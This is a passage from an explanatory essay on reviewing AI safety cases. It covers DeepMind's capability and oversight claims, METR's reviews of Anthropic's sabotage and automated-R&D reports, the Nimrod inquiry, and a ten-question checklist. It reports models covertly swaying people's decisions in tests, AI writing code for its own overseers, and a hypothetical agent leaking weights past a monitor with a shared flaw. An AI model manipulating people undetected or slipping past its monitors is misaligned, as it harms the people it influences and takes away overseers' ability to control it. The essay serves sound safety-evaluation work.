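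This counter-case succeeds against the claim that Gemini lacks the abilities in real use. The reviewers still thought the tests gave moderate support to the narrower claim that it doesn't reliably show the tested behaviours. They also point out that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate by testing behaviour alone. That seems right, but it applies to any such test, not just DeepMind's. DeepMind had claimed only that the model was "almost certainly incapable".

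**The oversight may not work.** DeepMind didn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or how they would shut it down. In its own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. AI may also produce more work than people can check, including code for the systems that oversee it. This is the strongest of the three counter-cases because the main claim relies on oversight and DeepMind had conceded several of the weaknesses.

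**Testing the product isn't enough.** A test of one version provides little evidence about the next if nobody controls the changes between them. The test system could be faulty, managers could weaken oversight later, and staff might lack the training to notice. This argument works as a warning to anyone who would deploy a model based on the paper alone. It is weaker as a criticism of DeepMind, because the company may have procedures that a paper about a model's abilities leaves out.

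DeepMind clarified the headline claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The published review includes no reply from the company. The reviewers add that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

### Judging the argument apart from the conclusion

A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so a review should judge the argument and the conclusion separately. METR did this well in its May 2026 review. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reached the same verdict on the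 argument after Anthropic proposed changes.

In its March review, METR objected partly to a staff survey in Anthropic's sabotage report. Anthropic had written that none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that three had first called it likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after a follow-up, which may have pressured them. This doesn't show that Opus 4.6 could do the job, but it makes the survey weak evidence that it couldn't.

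In March, METR also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That track record is relevant evidence, but it didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. A reviewer should distinguish what the developer could have known at the time from what it could only have learned later.

A verdict also depends on what the reviewer could see. The DeepMind reviewers had no model of the complete system, no record of hazards and their causes, no description of the oversight in use and no estimate of residual risk, though some of these may have existed inside the company. METR saw much more, including unredacted reports and answers to more than two dozen questions for its March review. During the 2025 review, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked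 for details, Anthropic investigated, found that this might be wrong and revised its report.

As a condition of access, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's March review. It didn't, though METR reworded one minor issue to protect confidential information. METR wants to limit this power to redactions in future. METR also resolved some issues through private correspondence, so readers can't check how those were resolved. METR (2026) published two versions of the review, one for each draft of Anthropic's report, and recommends the earlier one because it judges the report as METR first received it. Publishing the earlier version is good practice, since a review of only the final draft would hide the problems that the developer had to fix.

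### Who accepted the remaining risk?

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely reached an exposed part of a very hot pipe.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote most of the aircraft's safety case, the Ministry of Defence completed it, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He found that BAE Systems had left over 40% of the hazards "Open" and over 30% "Unclassified". A hazard could be both, so the figures can't be added. At a meeting in 2004, the company nevertheless gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the work properly. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read the reports.

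The Nimrod Review also found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. A good record is evidence, but mostly about frequent failures. The assumption also made the safety case feel like paperwork, when writing it was the best chance to find the danger.

A reviewer can catch this kind of failure early by asking for the status of every hazard or pathway before reading the summary. If 10 of the invented developer's 25 detailed pathways are still open, it hasn't finished, whatever total it reports. Each accepted risk should have a written record like the developer's for D. DeepMind stated its defeaters openly but didn't estimate how much risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers say a finished safety case should have no unresolved defeaters. This may not yet be possible for AI, but a developer can at least say which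 doubts it is accepting.

Few companies have clearly assigned responsibility for this decision. Stelling and colleagues gave the median company a score of 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, though Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

Someone also needs to reassess accepted risks. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse. The gap had made its previous assessment too favourable. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can request an external review of the new report but had not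 done so. He thinks the Trust should request one next time.

### Ten questions

The last column applies the questions to the invented developer's combined plan, with its reported risk of 0.75% and limit of 1%.

| Question | Pass | Failure | The four-pathway example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the claim name the harm, the system and the period? | You can tell which events it covers | "The model is safe" | Partly: the scope is clear, but the plan has no end date |
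| 2. Does the analysis cover the reviewer's own list? | Every omission has a reason | A pathway is missing without comment | Pass: it includes D and explains why it leaves out other companies' hosted models |
| 3. Does it cover combinations? | Joint events count under each pathway involved | Each team leaves them to another | Pass: an agent that gives thieves the weights counts under B and C |
| 4. Does each mitigation act on a particular step? | Every claimed effect has evidence | One measure gets credit everywhere | Pass: only 6 of 16 cells claim a reduction |
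| 5. Do the barriers fail independently? | Tests run them on the same cases | The author multiplies failure rates untested | Fail: a flaw shared by agent and monitor could add about 0.6 points |
| 6. Does the total include displacement? | There is an estimate for each type of attacker | Everyone who is blocked gives up | Fail: the 0.75% leaves it out |
| 7. Does the conclusion survive pessimistic figures? | The total stays within the limit | It holds only for the best guess | Fail: if the hosted safeguards fail 9% of the time, the total is 1.1% |
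| 8. Is there room for pathways nobody found? | The margin has a justification | The author silently assumes zero | Fail: only 0.25 points remain, with no argument that they are enough |
| 9. Did someone with authority accept each remaining risk? | A named person gives a reason | Open hazards sit behind a signature | Partly: there is a record for D but none for A, B or C |
| 10. What would reopen the case? | Specific events and a date | "We will review it as needed" | Partly: D has triggers, but a new internal agent should also reopen C |

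The displacement figure takes a short calculation. Under the earlier assumptions, people shut out of the hosted service add 0.6 points to D when outside defences fail a fifth of the time. The combined plan halves that failure rate, so 0.3 points return. Adding them to the 0.75% gives 1.05%, just over the limit, before the reviewer has considered the shared flaw or any missing pathway. (Counting years in which two pathways coincide only once lowers this to about 1.03%, which is still too high.)

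Passing the other questions doesn't make up for this. The reviewer should reject the claim that the plan keeps the risk within 1%, and ask the developer to fix the shared flaw first because it adds the most risk of the problems that have been quantified. Until then, the developer can claim only that its listed pathways leave a risk of 0.75% a year, assuming that its barriers fail independently and that nobody it blocks goes elsewhere.
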